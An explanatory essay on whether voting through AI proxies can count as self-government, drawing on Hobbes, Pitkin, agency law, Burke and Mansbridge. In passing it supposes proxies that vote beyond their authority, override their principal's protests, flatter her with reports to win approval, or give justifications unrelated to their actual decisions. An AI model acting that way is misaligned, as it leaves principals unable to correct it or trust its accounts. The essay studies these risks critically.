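# Whether Acting Through AI Proxies Can Count as Self-Government

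## What is the question, and what would an AI proxy do?

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes, speaks or bargains in the name of a particular person, its principal. People govern themselves when the decisions that bind them are their own, whether they decide individually or as a body. Citizens of large democracies already govern mostly through elected representatives, who read bills and vote on them. A member of parliament represents thousands of citizens, but an AI proxy would represent only one. Many proxies would reach the final decision together by voting or bargaining, whereas an AI governor would be a single system that makes public decisions for a whole population. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people who act through proxies still govern themselves, or whether self-government requires them to deliberate and decide in person or together.

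### Ana and the ten budget items

Suppose that a town of 1,000 residents, all of whom may vote, settles its budget directly. The council puts ten items to them, among them a new roof for the library and a playing field, and an item passes when more than half of the votes favour it. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different ballots, so a town that wanted a candidate for every combination of views would need more candidates than it has residents. Ana, who lives there, can take part in any of five ways:

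- (a) She reads an AI-written summary of the ten items and votes herself.
- (b) She tells a proxy how to vote, and it casts her ballot.
- (c) She lets a proxy predict how she would vote, and it casts that ballot.
- (d) She lets a proxy vote for whatever it judges good for her.
- (e) She lets a proxy bargain with other residents' proxies and vote as the bargain requires.

The proxy is a delegate in (b) and (c), where it does what Ana has said, or would say, she wants. It is a trustee in (d), where it follows its own judgment of what is good for her.

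Computer scientists have already tested something close to (c). *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies groups that vote repeatedly, such as small communities that share out a budget, under rules that balance influence across the rounds. When people miss rounds, the balancing goes wrong. The paper proposes giving each absent voter a model that learns their preferences from past votes and fills in the missing ones. In its tests, the models spread influence more equally, gave minorities a win more regularly, and rarely produced a winner that would have lost without them. But members of a real community also discuss, negotiate and sway one another, as the paper acknowledges, and a model of Ana's past votes has no access to those conversations.

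Not every absent voter wants a stand-in. *Generative AI voting* (2024) proposes offering AI representation only to people who intend to vote but don't because of low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust. A resident who stays at home in protest has made a decision, and a proxy that voted on their behalf would overrule it. The trials are no longer small. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI stand-ins for abstaining voters in 363 budgeting and election scenarios.

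### Where the proposal came from

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed "augmented democracy" in a 2018 TED talk. He noted that only 24 percent of New York's voters had taken part in the latest mayoral election. Direct democracy would require far more of them, since a single United States Congress had considered more than 9,000 bills across its two houses. Hidalgo concluded that citizens lack time and attention, and that more channels of communication would only use up more of both. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, made a similar proposal for "voting avatars", also based on low participation. When Madrid let its citizens vote electronically on the renovation of a major square, 8 percent of them did.

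Hidalgo's FAQ page, *Augmented Democracy*, explains how the system would work. A citizen sets up a "digital twin", a personal software agent, and gives it data. The citizen provides some of this data deliberately, such as by answering questionnaires and correcting the twin's mistakes. Other data comes from daily life, such as reading habits and purchases. The citizen then picks a prediction algorithm from a market to which anyone may contribute, and can switch to another at any time. The algorithm combines the citizen's data with information about a bill to predict how the citizen would vote. In the talk, Hidalgo added a control setting that lets the owner leave the twin on autopilot, have it ask before every decision, or choose something in between. For Ana, that setting ranges from (b) to (c).

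Hidalgo insisted that trials be unofficial, partly because he thought the software of the time could not yet produce a competent twin, but mainly because people learn about a new way of deciding by playing with it before anything depends on the result. The twins' decisions would bind nobody, and each owner could see only their own twin's decisions, though the system could publish totals. Graduate schools, libraries and nonprofits would run the first trials.

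How much Hidalgo wanted to hand over is less clear. In the talk, Hidalgo imagines a senate with as many senators as citizens, all of them software. On the later page, Hidalgo denies any wish to offload democracy to "a senate of digital twins" and presents their predicted votes as a starting point for public debate. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman takes the proposal at its most ambitious, describing bots that negotiate with one another to design and approve legislation, which is Ana's option (e). The proposal on Hidalgo's page is more modest. Twins would at first only vote on bills that professional politicians had drafted, and a bill without enough support would go back for rewriting.

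Hidalgo points out that if every twin copied the votes of its owner's congressman, the result would be present-day democracy. The example makes proxies look like a small step from current practice. But nobody would think that citizens with such twins had started to legislate, so the example also shows that we can learn little from the tally of votes about who is governing.

By 2025 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had made a capable twin much more feasible. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe such a proxy in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. It learns from its principal's voting history and earlier conversations, and needs to consult the principal on a new ballot question only when these do not clearly indicate a position. The principal can check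 and correct its guesses and decide how often it must ask.

Under this design, Ana's proxy might settle seven of the ten items on its own and consult her on the other three. Much then depends on how well it estimates its own certainty, because it won't consult her when it is confident but wrong. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, similarly lets the principal decide how much freedom the agent has, and compares the relationship to hiring a lawyer, who serves a client's interests with knowledge the client lacks. This comparison brings the proxy somewhat closer to (d).

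Schneier and Sanders also imagine ballots with hundreds of items and, more speculatively, a legislature in which millions of personal proxies debate and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a similar but more modest system that already exists. On this public platform, each user's agent learns the user's views in an interview and then deliberates with other agents while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct the output at any time.

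The writers themselves raise the strongest doubts in the excerpt. They argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. In their words, "The act of doing democracy makes democracy work." Citizens who leave their proxies to settle disputes and report the result could lose the capacity for democracy, and those who come to believe the proxy's version of their views could lose their own convictions. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (Schneier, 2023) had raised the worry more briefly two years earlier, describing a phone that continually votes in its owner's name and calling human deliberation crucial to democracy.

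In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, her review of the book for *Nature*, Virginia Eubanks (2025) thinks the worry should have counted for more. She objects that proxies that vote without consulting anyone put outputs ahead of the messy processes that form opinions and bind communities together. She traces the mistake to the book's premise that democracy is an information system that turns individual preferences into policy. Schneier and Sanders accept that preferences take shape in debate, so they and Eubanks disagree less about how politics works than about what losses greater responsiveness could make up for.

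### Three things self-government may mean

"Self-government" can refer to at least three things, so better data on proxies would not settle that dispute. One is correspondence, where decisions match what people want, whatever produced the match. Another is popular control, where people's choices influence decisions and steer them in a direction the people have set. The most demanding is participation, where people weigh the reasons and make the decisions themselves.

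If a town council never held a vote but guessed its residents' wishes perfectly, its decisions would correspond completely to those wishes, but the residents would have no control over them. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl make the same distinction about an individual's life. They argue that a life that expresses a person's aims is different from one that merely matches them, and that expression requires at least that the person's choices help to cause the result. They also hold that citizens who take no part in politics miss some of democracy's value, however the decisions turn out.

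Ana's five options do differently on each.

| Option | Correspondence | Popular control | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summary, own vote | As good as her grasp of the items | Yes, if the summary is fair | Yes |
| (b) Instructed proxy | High where her instructions cover the item | Yes | She decides; the proxy only casts the vote |
| (c) Predicting proxy | As good as the prediction | Indirect, through past choices and corrections | None, unless it asks her |
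| (d) Proxy that judges her good | Only where her good and her wishes coincide | Through appointing and dismissing it | None on the items |
| (e) Bargaining proxy | Possible for the package, weaker item by item | Through the terms she sets | None, unless she approves the bargain |

Correspondence can hold for the town even when it fails for Ana. Suppose that 600 residents favour the library roof and 400 oppose it, that everyone uses option (c), and that the proxies get one vote in ten wrong at random, recording 60 supporters as opponents and 40 opponents as supporters. The roof still passes, by 580 votes to 420, but 100 residents' proxies have voted against their views, and Ana may be one of those residents. If all 100 errors fell on supporters, the vote would be tied at 500 and the roof would fail. So a proxy system can serve a population well while misrepresenting many of its members, as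 long as the errors don't fall mostly on one side.

Bargaining complicates the idea of a match. Suppose 400 residents, including Ana, want only the roof, another 400 want only the playing field, and the remaining 200 want neither. In separate votes, each item loses by 600 to 400. If the proxies of the first two groups trade support, both items pass by 800 to 200. Ana is better off if the roof is worth more to her than her share of the field's cost, and the same goes for her trading partners. But the town has bought two things that a majority opposed, and Ana's ballot contains a vote for a playing field she did not want. Whether the outcome matches what people want depends on whether they are asked about each item or about the package. Ana's control over the outcome depends on how much the roof is worth to her, which she may never have told the proxy.

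The difference in popular control between (b) and (c) is clearest when people change their minds. If a neighbour persuades Ana that the playing field is a good idea, under (b) she changes her instruction. Under (c) the proxy votes as she would have last year unless she notices and steps in. Her past choices do influence the result, but they were choices about other things. Under (d) the conversation might make no difference. A proxy that predicts the field will raise her taxes could vote against it, even if its data show that she wants it, and still be doing its job.

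Even (a) can take some control away from the resident. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali view AI summaries more favorably than AI representatives, since a good summary makes it easier to take part. But *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024) adds the condition that the summary neither lose too much nor lean to one side. The paper cites a 2023 trial on public comments to a United States agency in which language models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so that trial's error rate is a poor guide to theirs. A resident who reads only the summary still depends on it, because they cannot tell what it left out.

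Lazar and Manuali accept that a well-made AI representative could track its principal's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they deny that anyone can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. They also object that a proxy built from an initial survey gives its principal no chance to be moved by people who disagree. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accordingly gives AI a task closer to (a), improving the reasoning that comes before any vote.

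Proxies need not reduce participation, however. Grandi tells a fictional story about Sylvia, a citizen who ignores her daily political agenda on most mornings and lets her avatar handle it. One night she finds that it is set to vote against extra visas for refugees, based on dubious sources she had read out of curiosity. She argues with it for five minutes and comes away with a firmer view on immigration. The story shows that the comparison depends on what the citizen would have done without a proxy. Option (c) reduces Ana's participation if she would otherwise have gone to the town meeting. If she would have stayed at home, it does not, and an occasional question from the proxy might lead her to participate a little.

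### The link to AI alignment

The same distinctions matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), discussed the idea that, roughly, people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence over the future because their AI can do for them whatever a hostile system could do to gain influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work. Its possible remedies include AI delegates that advocate for people with high fidelity and stay competitive. If such delegates worked, they could secure correspondence and perhaps popular control. They would not serve someone who values governing itself, because keeping influence this way means no longer exercising it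 in person. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) allows that people might reject a full replacement of human participation, even by AIs robustly aligned to their users' interests. It also predicts that competition will push organisations towards replacement even against their wishes, so a commitment to keep people in key decisions would need the force of law.

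## When does another agent's act count as one's own?

If a lawyer signs a lease on Ana's behalf, Ana becomes the tenant, even if she was asleep at the time. Thomas Hobbes gave an early and still influential explanation of why in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). Using terms from the theatre, he calls the person who speaks or acts for someone else the "actor" and the person who owns those words and actions the "author". Owning an action resembles owning goods. Just as the owner of a horse can let a friend ride it, the author of an action can give someone else the right to perform it, which Hobbes calls "authority".

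A promise that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it, though only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". If the actor pretended to have authority, the promise binds the actor alone. People who deal with an actor without knowing what authority he has do so at their own risk.

On this account, Ana's ballot is her own act if she commissioned the proxy to cast it, even if the proxy, acting within that commission, misjudges how she would have voted. A proxy that votes without her commission has not acted for her, even when it votes exactly as she would have.

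Hobbes also says that people can represent inanimate things, as a rector represents a church or an overseer represents a bridge. A bridge cannot be an author because it cannot give anyone authority, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. The chapter does not consider the reverse case, in which a thing such as an AI proxy represents a person, but two of its rules are still relevant. If a proxy cannot be an author, it cannot appoint a second program on its own authority, and any authority the second program has must come from Ana. The rule about pretended authority also assumes an actor who can bear the consequences. A human impostor who signs a lease in Ana's name owes the rent, but if a program casts a ballot that she never commissioned, nobody is liable as the impostor would be unless the law makes the program's maker or operator liable.

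### Authorization and accountability

In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964) calls Hobbes's definition of representation incomplete and one-sided, because the representative gains a right to act while the represented gain only obligations. She remarks that undergraduates who learn that Hobbes's sovereign is a "representative" often conclude that he must consult his subjects' wishes, though nothing in the definition requires him to.

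Pitkin generalized the objection in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she classed authorization as a "formalistic" view, one about the institutional arrangements around representation. An authorization view concerns how the representative got the position. An accountability view concerns whether the represented can punish or remove the representative afterwards. Pitkin thought both views lacked a standard for what the representative should do in between, and her own definition adds one.

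Suppose Ana gives her proxy unlimited authority on Monday and can dismiss it on Friday. On Wednesday it decides all ten budget items at random. The proxy holds its position legitimately and Ana can remove it, so it passes both formal tests, but it has hardly represented her.

However, accountability can mean more than the power to punish. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (also summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) distinguishes sanctions from "giving an account", or explaining what one did and why. She argues that sanctions often fail, and that it can be better to select a representative who already shares the principal's goals and then keep talking with them. This approach suits software better than punishment does, since a fine or a dismissal gives a program no obvious reason to behave. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with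 AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose something close to Mansbridge's model for people who own shares through mutual funds. Each investor's proxy would report its votes as it cast them, explain its reasons and accept corrections. This makes the proxy accountable only if investors read the reports and the stated reasons are the ones that produced the vote. The second condition may fail, because a language model can write a fluent justification that played no part in its decision.

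### What the law of agency requires

Courts have developed detailed rules for when one person's act binds another, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes the American ones. An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that they want an agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done.

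An agent must also stay within the scope of its authority. If Ana authorizes a proxy to vote on ten budget items and the council adds an eleventh, on closing the school, the proxy has no authority to vote on that item, no matter how confidently it predicts her opinion. She can revoke its authority at any time, even if she had agreed not to, and the revocation takes effect when the proxy has notice of it. Its authority can also lapse without her revoking it, if circumstances change so much that the proxy should conclude she would no longer agree.

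A principal can also adopt an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the principal is then bound as if the agent had been authorized from the start. But the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Ana does not meet that standard if she taps "approve all" on a list of votes she has not read. In a secret ballot, there is also no way to remove her vote once the council has counted it, even if she disowns it. A voting proxy therefore needs to have her authority beforehand or show her a draft ballot while she can still change it.

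Outsiders need to know whether an agent is genuine. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, describes an American case in which a man used an e-mail address at a company's domain to buy scrap railcars. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court held that the address alone did not give the seller good reason to think the man could commit the company to the purchase. By the same reasoning, a ballot from software registered in Ana's name would not show the town clerk that she had authorized the software to vote.

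Some acts cannot be delegated, whatever the authorization. An opinion of the Florida Attorney General notes that an agent with a power of attorney can do whatever the principal could lawfully do, except acts "so peculiarly personal" that nobody can delegate them. The opinion adds that these include voting and registering to vote, unless a statute provides otherwise. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets others make many decisions for adults who lack the mental capacity to do so, but it does not let anyone consent to marriage, sexual relations or an adoption on their behalf. The Act's part on *Persons who lack capacity* also excludes voting in elections and referendums. The Small Places' *Mental incapacity is not a legal incapacity to vote* points out that these adults keep their own right to vote. If they don't use it, the Act does not let anyone else vote for them.

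### Why shareholders may delegate more freely than citizens

Proxy voting is routine in company elections. American law even allows irrevocable proxies. For example, a lender can hold a borrower's voting rights as security for a loan, and according to the American Law Institute, the borrower's death need not end the arrangement. Fund managers vote the shares of millions of investors who never instruct them.

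Public elections are much stricter about proxies. In the United Kingdom, a voter needs a reason such as illness, work or travel to appoint a proxy, and one person may act for at most four others, no more than two of whom live in the country. Dutch voters can hand a signed polling card to another voter without giving a reason, but nobody may cast more than two proxy votes, and they must cast them together with their own. In both countries the proxy must also be a voter, so an AI system would not qualify.

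One reason for the difference is that a shareholder's vote comes with property. It grows with the size of the holding, and the owner can sell it along with the share. Citizens hold equal votes that they may not sell, and they use them to decide rules that bind everyone else. Another reason is the danger of pressure and vote-buying, which explains the limits on how many votes one person can collect. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have criticized even the Dutch rules for endangering the secrecy and equality of the vote.

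These reasons don't all apply to AI proxies in the same way. Ana's proxy holds only one vote, but the company that runs it might hold thousands, which the limits exist to prevent. Secrecy also conflicts with accountability. Ana needs a record of how her proxy voted to correct it, but a vote-buyer or a bullying relative could demand to see that record. A human proxy at a polling station leaves no such record, so Ana can't check how that person voted.

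Hobbes would have found it odd that shareholders today rarely attend meetings, while citizens mostly have to cast their own ballots. Pitkin points to a passage in *Leviathan* about companies of merchants engaged in foreign trade, where Hobbes wants every member to be free to attend the assembly and inspect the accounts because each is after his own gain. For the state, he preferred a single sovereign.

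Fulay and colleagues call shareholder voting a test bed for AI representation in general. It could show how well proxies predict votes and whether principals read the proxies' reports. It is a weaker guide to whether citizens should be allowed to delegate their ballots, because the main objections to such delegation involve features that company votes lack.

### Is the proxy only a tool?

These requirements don't apply if an AI proxy is a tool. A pen needs no authorization, and if the proxy is like a pen, the vote it casts is Ana's. DeMott takes this view of computer programs, which cannot be agents in law because they are not persons who can hold rights and duties. On this view, a program that makes contracts is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine, so the user bears the consequences even when it malfunctions in an unforeseen way. An employer can sometimes escape liability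 for an employee who was acting for their own purposes, but the user of a program has no such defence.

This makes the tool view less attractive for Ana than it looks. When her proxy votes on the school without authority, she can say that the vote was not hers if the proxy is an agent, but not if it is a tool.

DeMott wrote about programs that made transactions within preset limits. Current systems have much more discretion. Desai (2026) describes AI agents as software that perceives the world, reasons and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science and law both have ways to deal with incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have done much less work on loyalty and on the third parties an agent interacts with. Neither issue arises with a tool like a typewriter, but loyalty matters for a proxy that bargains with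 other residents' proxies, especially if one company runs them all.

One way to draw the line is to ask whether the vote could still come out differently given everything Ana has decided. It could not if she votes with a pen, or under option (b), where she has told the proxy how to vote. It could under option (c), because two companies' models, given the same data about her, might vote differently on the playing field. In that case the choice of model has settled the item, and the vote is hers only if she authorized the model to settle it. Options (d) and (e) leave even more undecided. An AI-written summary under (a) could also change her vote, but only by changing her own judgment.

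By this test, the tool view fits only proxy (b). DeMott's rule can still be right about liability, because the law often makes people pay for things they didn't decide. For example, a dog's owner may owe damages for the dog's bite, even though the bite isn't the owner's act.

### How specific, how recent and how free?

Ana could tell her proxy to vote against the playing field, to oppose anything that raises her taxes, to vote as she would, or to do whatever is good for her. Each instruction leaves more to the proxy than the one before. Hobbes would accept them all, since he allows authors to give authority "without stint", and agency law also allows broad grants of authority. But the broader the authority, the less of the resulting ballot is Ana's own work, and under the last instruction she decides little beyond appointing the proxy. It seems sensible to require at least that she know which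 items the proxy will decide and on what basis, and that it return serious or unexpected items, such as the school, to her.

Self-government should require more recent authorization than agency law does. In agency law, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts. If a neighbour changed Ana's mind last night and she told nobody, her proxy still has authority to cast the old vote this morning. That makes sense in commerce, where other people rely on what agents agree to. Under (b) and (c), nobody has a comparable claim to rely on Ana's ballot, so her authorization could expire before each vote with little burden on anyone else. A renewal that took as long as voting would defeat the purpose of having a proxy, but showing her a draft ballot and asking her to approve it would take a few minutes.

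Consent also has to be free, and competition could pressure people into giving it. Suppose 400 of the town's 1,000 residents usually vote, including Ana, and proxies begin voting on behalf of another 300. If Ana keeps voting in person, her share of the vote falls from one in 400 to one in 700. She has lost influence but has no complaint, since her share was larger only because 600 residents stayed at home.

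Option (e) is more troubling. Suppose 700 proxies strike bargains on all ten items the night before the vote. Ana, who has refused a proxy, wakes to find a majority already assembled for every item. She still has her ballot, but she had no chance to offer her support for the playing field in return for votes for the library roof. If she gives in and appoints a proxy next year, her authorization will be knowing and deliberate, but it will be poor evidence that she accepts the system. Hobbes would not have been troubled, since he thought that fear does not in itself invalidate a promise, but few people would now apply that view to consent to a voting system. The town could reduce the pressure by publishing proposed bargains and giving residents who act in person enough time to join or oppose them.

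There is little evidence on how strong this pressure would be. Fulay and colleagues report that most small shareholders do not vote, which gives activist investors and the firms that advise on proxy votes outsized influence. But when the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose among several voting policies, only 2 percent of those eligible signed up. So losing influence does not by itself lead many people to delegate, at least where each person has little at stake and must choose from a few ready-made policies. Residents who saw their neighbours' proxies winning money for their own streets might react differently.

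### Must a society authorize its decisions?

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Joe Slater (2025) argues that a society's autonomy, like a person's, depends on authorizing certain decisions. He starts from a proposal to replace elected politicians with single-issue legislatures, each made up of about 300 citizens chosen by lot. Alexander Guerrero defends this system as more responsive to the public and better at governing. Slater responds by imagining an AI governor called Landru, which learns what people want from surveys and social media and makes better policies than the politicians did. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to defer to it on everything. If responsiveness and good government were all that mattered, a society able to build Landru ought to use it, but Slater thinks something would still be missing.

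He gives the example of an office assistant who orders new furniture without permission. This wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have asked for the furniture later. If the employer has told the assistant to make a wide range of decisions, including important ones, the assistant no longer wrongs anyone, but the employer may still feel that something is missing from their own involvement.

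Slater explains this through the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy. Autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by decisions that make them responsible for the shape of their lives. They are responsible in this sense only if they can recognize their lives as the result of their own choices and are liable for the consequences. Slater assumes that similar conditions hold for groups and draws two requirements from them. First, authorization has to be regular, because autonomy is a feature of a whole life or history, so one referendum on Landru would not be enough. Second, the public needs access to the reasons for a policy, because people can't properly answer for decisions they know nothing about. Only some citizens need to understand those reasons, as long as they can explain them to others. Slater would therefore accept laws drafted by an AI if the public could learn the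 reasons for them and then approve them, perhaps by a vote.

The assistant example creates a problem for this argument. In its second version, the employer has authorized the decisions in both Hobbes's sense and the legal sense, but has no part in making them. Slater's "authorization" thus already includes some participation, and anyone who thinks a general commission is enough can reply that he has assumed what he needed to prove. It is also hard to decide how much information authorization should require. Slater counts the election of representatives as a form of authorization, though most voters know little about most of the laws their representatives pass. If that much ignorance is acceptable, a citizen who instructs a proxy and reads its monthly report seems to meet the standard easily.

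Slater's argument is a stronger objection when proxies cast the authorizing vote itself. Suppose that Landru, an AI, drafts a policy, and the town approves it in a vote where AI proxies cast every resident's ballot. That approval has no more authority than the residents' earlier decisions to appoint the proxies. If proxies had renewed those appointments too, the policy would rest on no recent human decision. Regular authorization, as Slater understands it, therefore requires people to cast some votes themselves, most obviously those on what the proxies may do.

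### Can 1,000 authorizations add up to one?

Even if every resident has authorized a proxy freely, recently and in detail, the town may not have authorized what the proxies decide together. For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person only through a single representative who acts for all of its members with the consent of each. Residents with 1,000 separate proxies have no such representative. An assembly can serve as one, with the majority speaking for the whole, but then each resident must have authorized the assembly as well as their own proxy in it.

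The extra step matters because residents who appoint proxies do not thereby authorize a rule for counting the proxies' predictions, and that rule can decide the outcome. A predicting proxy estimates the probability that its principal would vote yes. Fulay and colleagues note that a fund could either round each probability to a yes or a no, or add up the probabilities as they are. Suppose the proxies of 600 residents each give a 40 percent chance that their principal favours the playing field, and the proxies of the other 400 each give 90 percent. With rounding, the field loses by 600 votes to 400. If the same probabilities are added without rounding, the expected number of yes votes is 0.4 × 600 + 0.9 × 400 = 600, so the field wins by 600 to 400.

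*Speaking for Others* (Salkin 2024) studies people who come to represent a group because an audience treats them as the group's spokespeople. If a resident goes to a council meeting to complain about her own street, the council may take her to speak for the whole neighbourhood. In an 1895 speech in Atlanta, Booker T. Washington made concessions on behalf of Black Americans, who had never elected him to do so. Salkin distinguishes this standing from authorization by the group. A tally of proxy votes could acquire the same standing just because officials and newspapers treat it as a town's decision.

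If 300 residents refuse to appoint a proxy, the budget still binds them. Hobbes wanted every member to consent, but no modern town could meet that standard for its budget. Towns rely on procedures the community has adopted, and those who lose a vote accept the result because the procedure was theirs too. The town would make the proxies' decisions its own only if it adopted the proxy system by a vote in which residents cast their own ballots, and settled how to count predictions, what the proxies may trade and how a resident can withdraw.

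Even that vote might not cover everything. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who acts for several principals in a deal between them must tell each of them so and treat them fairly. If one company's model ran 900 of the town's proxies, an update could shift hundreds of votes overnight without any resident changing their mind. The town would then nearly have the single representative Hobbes described, except that nobody would have chosen it for that role.

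## Should a proxy follow instructions or its own judgment?

Even when Ana has authorized a proxy to act for her, it may be unclear whether the proxy should follow her wishes or its own judgment, such as when she wants a playing field but its calculations favor not having one. Political theorists have long argued about the same choice for human representatives, who may act as delegates, following their constituents' instructions, or as trustees, using their own judgment.

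### Burke at Bristol

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of the British parliament. One told them that a member should obey their instructions. The other, Edmund Burke, disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He accepted that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and put their interests before his own. But he thought a member also owes them his own judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to suit their opinion.

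Burke thought government was a matter of reason, and that instructions fix the conclusion before the discussion starts. The people who decide may then be three hundred miles away from those who hear the arguments. He conceded that the voters' will should prevail if government were only a matter of will. He also held that a member of Parliament, once elected, serves the whole nation. If Bristol's voters formed a hasty opinion that would plainly harm everyone else, their member should not try to put it into effect.

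Burke later acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues. By 1780 he had no chance of winning Bristol again, so he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol's voters could remove a trustee they disliked, but they had to wait six years and could not keep him out of parliament.

How much of Burke's argument applies to an AI proxy depends on what the proxy does. Distance no longer matters, because the proxy can send any new argument to Ana's phone and ask whether it changes her mind. Under options (b) to (d), the proxy also attends no debate. It marks ten boxes, and Ana can instruct it after the town has finished arguing. Burke's reasoning fits option (e) better, because a proxy that bargains learns things Ana did not know when she instructed it.

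Burke's view of the national interest, however, counts against personal trustees. He insisted that parliament was not a congress of ambassadors from rival interests. A thousand proxies, each pursuing the good of one resident, would be much like such a congress.

### Pitkin's answer

Pitkin called this dispute the mandate-independence controversy and described several positions between its extremes. On the strictest view, a representative acts only on explicit instructions. A second view allows some discretion but requires the representative to consult constituents before doing anything new or controversial. A third lets the representative do what constituents would probably want until they say otherwise. On a fourth, only campaign promises bind the representative, and on the loosest, constituents have no right even to demand promises. A proxy's designer could offer all of these as settings,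 and Hidalgo's control for the digital twin roughly covers the first three.

Pitkin thought imitation was a poor guide even for someone with a single principal. She imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would give up on the figures and probably decide badly, and she can hardly have a duty to do the same for him. But a proxy meant to predict its principal's choices has to reproduce such mistakes. If Ana would have mistaken the library roof loan for a grant, a perfectly accurate predictor votes as though it were a grant.

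Pitkin defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". In the fuller version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the representative must really act and need not wait for orders. But the represented must be people capable of their own action and judgment, and they must not object to what the representative does in their name. Their wishes must be potentially relevant even when the representative is not acting on them.

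This rules out some trustees. Parents who choose a toddler's meals act in the child's interest, but they do not represent the child in Pitkin's sense, because the child cannot yet make a judgment for them to answer to. A proxy that would vote against the playing field to keep Ana's taxes down, however strongly she protested, treats her like the toddler. It would represent her if her protest could change the vote, or at least delay it until they had dealt with the disagreement. A proxy can therefore meet Pitkin's standard in a month when Ana says nothing, and a vote that happens to please her is not enough to meet it.

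The definition helps less when Ana's wishes and interests keep conflicting. Pitkin accepts that a representative in this position must fail either as a delegate or as a trustee, and says only that the conflict must not be serious and persistent. This gives a rough warning sign. A proxy that overrules its principal month after month has stopped representing her, even if it is right every time.

### Whose good, whose judgment, and what about sanctions?

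Andrew Rehfeld argued in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the choice between delegate and trustee conflates three questions: whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or only of some, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the prospect of reward or punishment, such as re-election, affects what the representative does. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight types of representative instead of two.

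Burke aimed at the good of the nation, relied on his own judgment and was little affected by the threat of defeat. Ana's proxy under (d) also relies on its own judgment, but it aims only at her good. Under (b), Ana decides both what to aim for and how to judge the issue. She can tell the proxy to support the playing field for the sake of other people's children, which a proxy that aimed only at her benefit would have no reason to do. A town could also offer a proxy that judges for itself what is good for the town, which would be much closer to Burke.

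An AI proxy might respond strongly to sanctions, in Rehfeld's sense, even if it has no information about them. The company that sells the proxy can lose customers, so it may train the proxy to keep them happy.

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, distinguished four ways in which American legislators represent people, and AI proxies could copy all of them:

- In promissory representation, legislators keep or break the promises they made while campaigning. The counterpart is a proxy whose maker publishes how it will vote, so that Ana can appoint it on that basis.
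- In anticipatory representation, legislators do what they expect voters to approve of at the next election. A proxy trained on its users' ratings would similarly cast the votes it expects Ana to like when she reads its report.
- In gyroscopic representation, legislators follow their own principles and experience, and voters choose them for those principles. Ana might appoint a proxy built by an association of library users and leave it alone.
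- In surrogate representation, legislators speak for people outside their own districts. An agent that argues for a viewpoint could do this for residents who have no proxy.

An anticipatory proxy can vote differently from a predicting one, though the two may look alike. Ana might vote against the roof today but be delighted with it next year, and a proxy that aims at her later approval would vote for it. Such a proxy might also learn that it can win her approval more easily with a flattering report than with a good vote.

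The gyroscopic form matters most for AI because it lets people give up control over particular votes without accepting a superior. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, contrasts it with Burke's trustee, a word that suggests someone wiser than the people served. A gyroscopic representative may be much like the constituents. Constituents have no power over the representative's behaviour after the election, but they remain in charge in the sense that they have changed the legislature by putting someone with a known direction into it. Selecting a like-minded representative works only if voters have good information about why that person agrees with them, or about the record that reveals those reasons.

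Part of Mansbridge's case against closely controlling representatives comes from psychology. In one experiment, people solved puzzles over three sessions, and the researchers paid some of them for the second session only. In the third session, with the experimenter out of the room, those people did fewer puzzles than people who were never paid. Mansbridge concludes that close control can weaken the motivation of legislators who already care about their work. There is no obvious reason to expect the same effect in software, so Ana can check every vote without making her proxy perform worse.

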